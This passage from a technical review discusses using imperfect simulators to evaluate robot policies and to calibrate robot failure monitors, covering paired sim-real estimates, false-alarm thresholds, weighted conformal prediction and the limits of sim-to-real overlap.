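*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applied prediction-powered inference to a Franka arm that picks up toy kitchen items. The researchers made 3D models of about 120 real objects, each from one photo, and added up to about 2,100 more from a public collection. Each trial earned partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. For each real starting position, they averaged the scores of 20 simulated attempts with starting positions within a 2 cm square, to reduce the role of luck. Each comparison used 60 paired evaluations.

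| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, one task | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The variances in the first row suggest a saving of up to 48%. The actual saving is smaller, partly because the method uses confidence intervals that are valid for any sample size, which are wider than the usual approximations. The extra width is useful because, in tests on artificial data, the control-variate intervals missed the true value too often in some settings, particularly when simulated data were plentiful. This happened because the method estimated both β and the variance from the same few pairs.

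In the last row, the policy averaged a score of 0.98 on the robot. It hardly ever failed, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict, and subtracting its results only added noise.

The guarantee also requires the extra scenes to come from the same population as the paired ones. Here the extra objects came from a different source, and π0's average score in simulation was 0.77 on them and 0.82 on the models of the real objects. That difference could be chance, but if the extra objects are harder, the real trials can't correct for it, because none of them used those objects. *Beyond Binary Success* uses the same kind of estimate with scenes rebuilt from images, and makes the same assumption.

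In other tests, the gain varied with the correlation between simulated and real results. In *Sim2Val*, a driving simulator that reconstructs recorded drives had correlations above 0.9 with real measurements, and the variance of the estimate fell by 70 to 83%. For a four-legged robot's speed errors, the correlation was 0.07 and the gain was practically zero. Fitting a correction to 50 of the 200 pairs of simulated and real trials raised the correlation to 0.62. The corrected estimate then needed 145 pairs to match 200 ordinary trials, which the paper presents as a 38% advantage. Including the 50 pairs used for fitting brings the total to 195, five fewer than the 200 ordinary trials.

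Exact pairs are sometimes impossible because nobody knows where the real objects were to the millimetre. Luo, Watson and colleagues (*X4Val*, 2026) avoided pairing in a block-stacking task. They trained a network to predict success from the first camera image, using 5,000 simulated rollouts and then 100 real ones. They also photographed 200 real starting scenes without running the robot. They estimated the success rate as the average prediction for the photographs, corrected by the average prediction error on the real rollouts. The prediction for each real rollout came from a network that had not trained on it. Simulation only helps train the predictor, so a mismatch with reality can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. The estimate was more precise than a plain average of the real results in every version they tried. With 200 photographs and 100 rollouts, though, even a perfect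 predictor could cut the variance by at most two thirds.

### From success rates to false alarms

These experiments all estimated averages over every rollout, but a false-alarm rate is a share of successful rollouts only. A rollout that succeeds in reality may fail in simulation, so the engineer can't just pair real false alarms with simulated ones. One solution is to give each rollout a number Z: −α if it succeeds without an alarm, 1 − α if it succeeds but triggers one, and 0 if it fails. The average of Z is at most zero exactly when the false-alarm rate is at most α. The engineer can then apply the paired estimate to Z, as was done for success.

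This checks only one threshold. To choose a threshold, the engineer could start with a very high one and lower it step by step while an upper confidence limit on the average of Z stays below zero. False alarms can only become more common as the threshold falls, so stopping at the first failed check keeps the overall risk of a bad choice at the level of a single test. A conformal threshold is a quantile, and both *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* leave quantiles to future work.

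False alarms are also harder to estimate than success because they are rare. If half of 20 real trials succeed and the target false-alarm rate is 10%, the engineer can expect one false alarm, which is hardly enough to measure a correlation. If there are 13 real successes and no false alarms in simulation or in the real trials, the estimated bias is zero, but the real false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. A method with valid confidence intervals would show this uncertainty, but the corrected estimate alone would not.

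A large mismatch between real and simulated scores also limits the gain. Suppose a threshold produces false alarms in 10% of real successes and 40% of simulated ones. Even if every real false alarm also occurs in simulation, the correlation between the two can't exceed 0.41. With that correlation, 20 real successes plus unlimited simulation are worth at most 24 real successes alone.

Finally, the simulated and real trials in each pair must run the same policy. *R2S-Eval* doesn't meet this requirement because it used separately trained policies. SAFECAST's transfer test almost certainly used two versions of π0, so it wouldn't meet it either.

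### Reweighting the calibration rollouts

*Weighted conformal prediction* keeps the calibration rollouts but counts some more than others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced it for cases where the conditions x occur in different proportions in calibration and deployment, but the scores under any given condition behave the same way. The weight w(x) is how likely x is in deployment divided by how likely it is in calibration. For a new rollout with condition x, the threshold is the smallest h that satisfies

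total weight of calibration scores up to h ≥ (1 − α) × (w₁ + … + wₙ + w(x)).

With equal weights, this is the simple conformal threshold from the first section. The new rollout's weight appears only on the right-hand side, so no finite threshold satisfies the condition if that weight exceeds a share α of the total.

Suppose an engineer has 20 successful rollouts in bright light and 20 in dim light, and the robot will work in dim light 90% of the time. Each dim rollout gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each bright one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. For a new rollout in dim light, the weights add up to 41.8, including 1.8 for the new rollout itself. With α = 0.10, recorded rollouts with a combined weight of at least 37.62 must score at or below the threshold, so one dim and two bright rollouts can score above it.

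Unequal weights make the result less stable, since a few rollouts decide most of it. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is 40²/65.6, or about 24, for these 40 rollouts.

In practice, the engineer has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration conditions from deployment conditions, then use its estimated odds that x comes from deployment as the weight for x. This requires observations from deployment but no labelled outcomes. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on aircraft-wing noise data with five input variables. Under an artificial shift, ordinary conformal intervals missed 17.8% of the values, against a target of 10%, while intervals with estimated weights missed 9%.

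A failure monitor adds two requirements. The condition x should be something known before the arm moves, such as the light level or the object's position, or the threshold will change during the rollout. And because the calibration set contains only successes, the weights should compare how often x occurs among successes in each setting. Weights computed from all trials would give the same threshold if the policy were equally likely to succeed under a given x in both settings, because the success rates would cancel. They may not cancel when one setting is a simulator and the other is a real robot.

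### When simulated and real images barely overlap

Weights only change how much each existing rollout counts. If the calibration set has no rollouts in dim light, weighting cannot estimate the scores that dim light produces. Formally, weighting requires that every condition that can occur in deployment also be possible in calibration.

Camera images from a simulator rarely satisfy this. A good classifier can identify nearly every simulated image by its textures or shadows and give it a weight close to zero. If 999 of 1,000 simulated successes get a weight of 0.001 and one unusually realistic rollout gets a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about four. A new real rollout that the classifier scores as 99% likely to be real gets a weight of 99. That is 98% of the total weight, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

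Limiting the classifier's probabilities, for example to between 1% and 99%, prevents infinite weights but adds no information about real images. If all the simulated images hit the lower limit, they get equal weights and the effective sample size is a misleading 1,000, even though none looks real. An engineer should therefore check how well the classifier separates the two sets before relying on the effective sample size.

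Another option is to weight by a few physical quantities instead of whole images. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that this works if only those quantities shift and their relationship to the images stays the same. Weighting by object position could correct a simulator that places the mug near the gripper too often. It couldn't correct a simulator whose mug looks different from the real one, because the failure scores would then differ even with the mug in the same place. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) combines such weights with paired trials to train control policies. It compares joint positions and velocities, for which overlap between simulation and reality is more plausible than for images.

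*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026), a study of laboratory devices that handle tiny amounts of liquid, makes the same distinction. Its plan, written before the tests, included a prediction that in one case weighting would restore the promised coverage only by producing infinite intervals.

Even with good overlap, the original guarantee assumes exact weights. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) derives limits on the actual error rate that depend on how wrong the weights are and how much the scores change under the same conditions. *WATCH* (2025) describes a test that can detect either problem during use, but it requires the outcomes of new cases and can't distinguish between the two problems.

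### What researchers have tested on failure monitors

None of these studies used paired simulated trials or weights to set a robot failure monitor's threshold. The closest use of weights is in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which calibrates anomaly detectors on normal cases, much as a failure monitor is calibrated on successes. The method was not tested on robots.

| Method | Tested on | Tested on a robot monitor |
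|---|---|---|
| Paired real and simulated trials | Success rates of robot arms, driving measurements, a walking robot's speed errors | No |
| Weighted conformal threshold | Wing noise, general anomaly detection | No |
| Threshold with a margin for shift | Runtime checks of formal requirements, including on a Franka arm | Yes |
| New thresholds from a short real run | RAPT's humanoid | Yes |

Recent failure monitors still treat all calibration rollouts equally, including *Robot-WATCHDOG* and the monitor in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. The second monitor averages the thresholds from 32 random halves of its calibration rollouts. This makes the threshold depend less on any one split, but averaging doesn't help when conditions change, because every half comes from the same conditions.

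The margin in the third row comes from *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), whose monitor predicts whether a system will violate a formal requirement. The engineer states how far deployment may differ from calibration, and the method widens its safety margin to cover every shift up to that size. It needs neither pairs nor weights, but guarding against the worst case can make the monitor miss many failures. Total variation, a common measure of such shifts, is the largest change in the probability of any event. If it is at most 0.05, a threshold set for 5% false alarms guarantees at most 10% after the shift. In the kitchen example from the first section, the scores of successful rollouts shift by 0.38 on this measure. Without further information about the shift, a monitor could guarantee at most 10% false alarms only by never raising an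 alarm, whereas one recalibrated on successes from the new kitchen caught 76% of failures.
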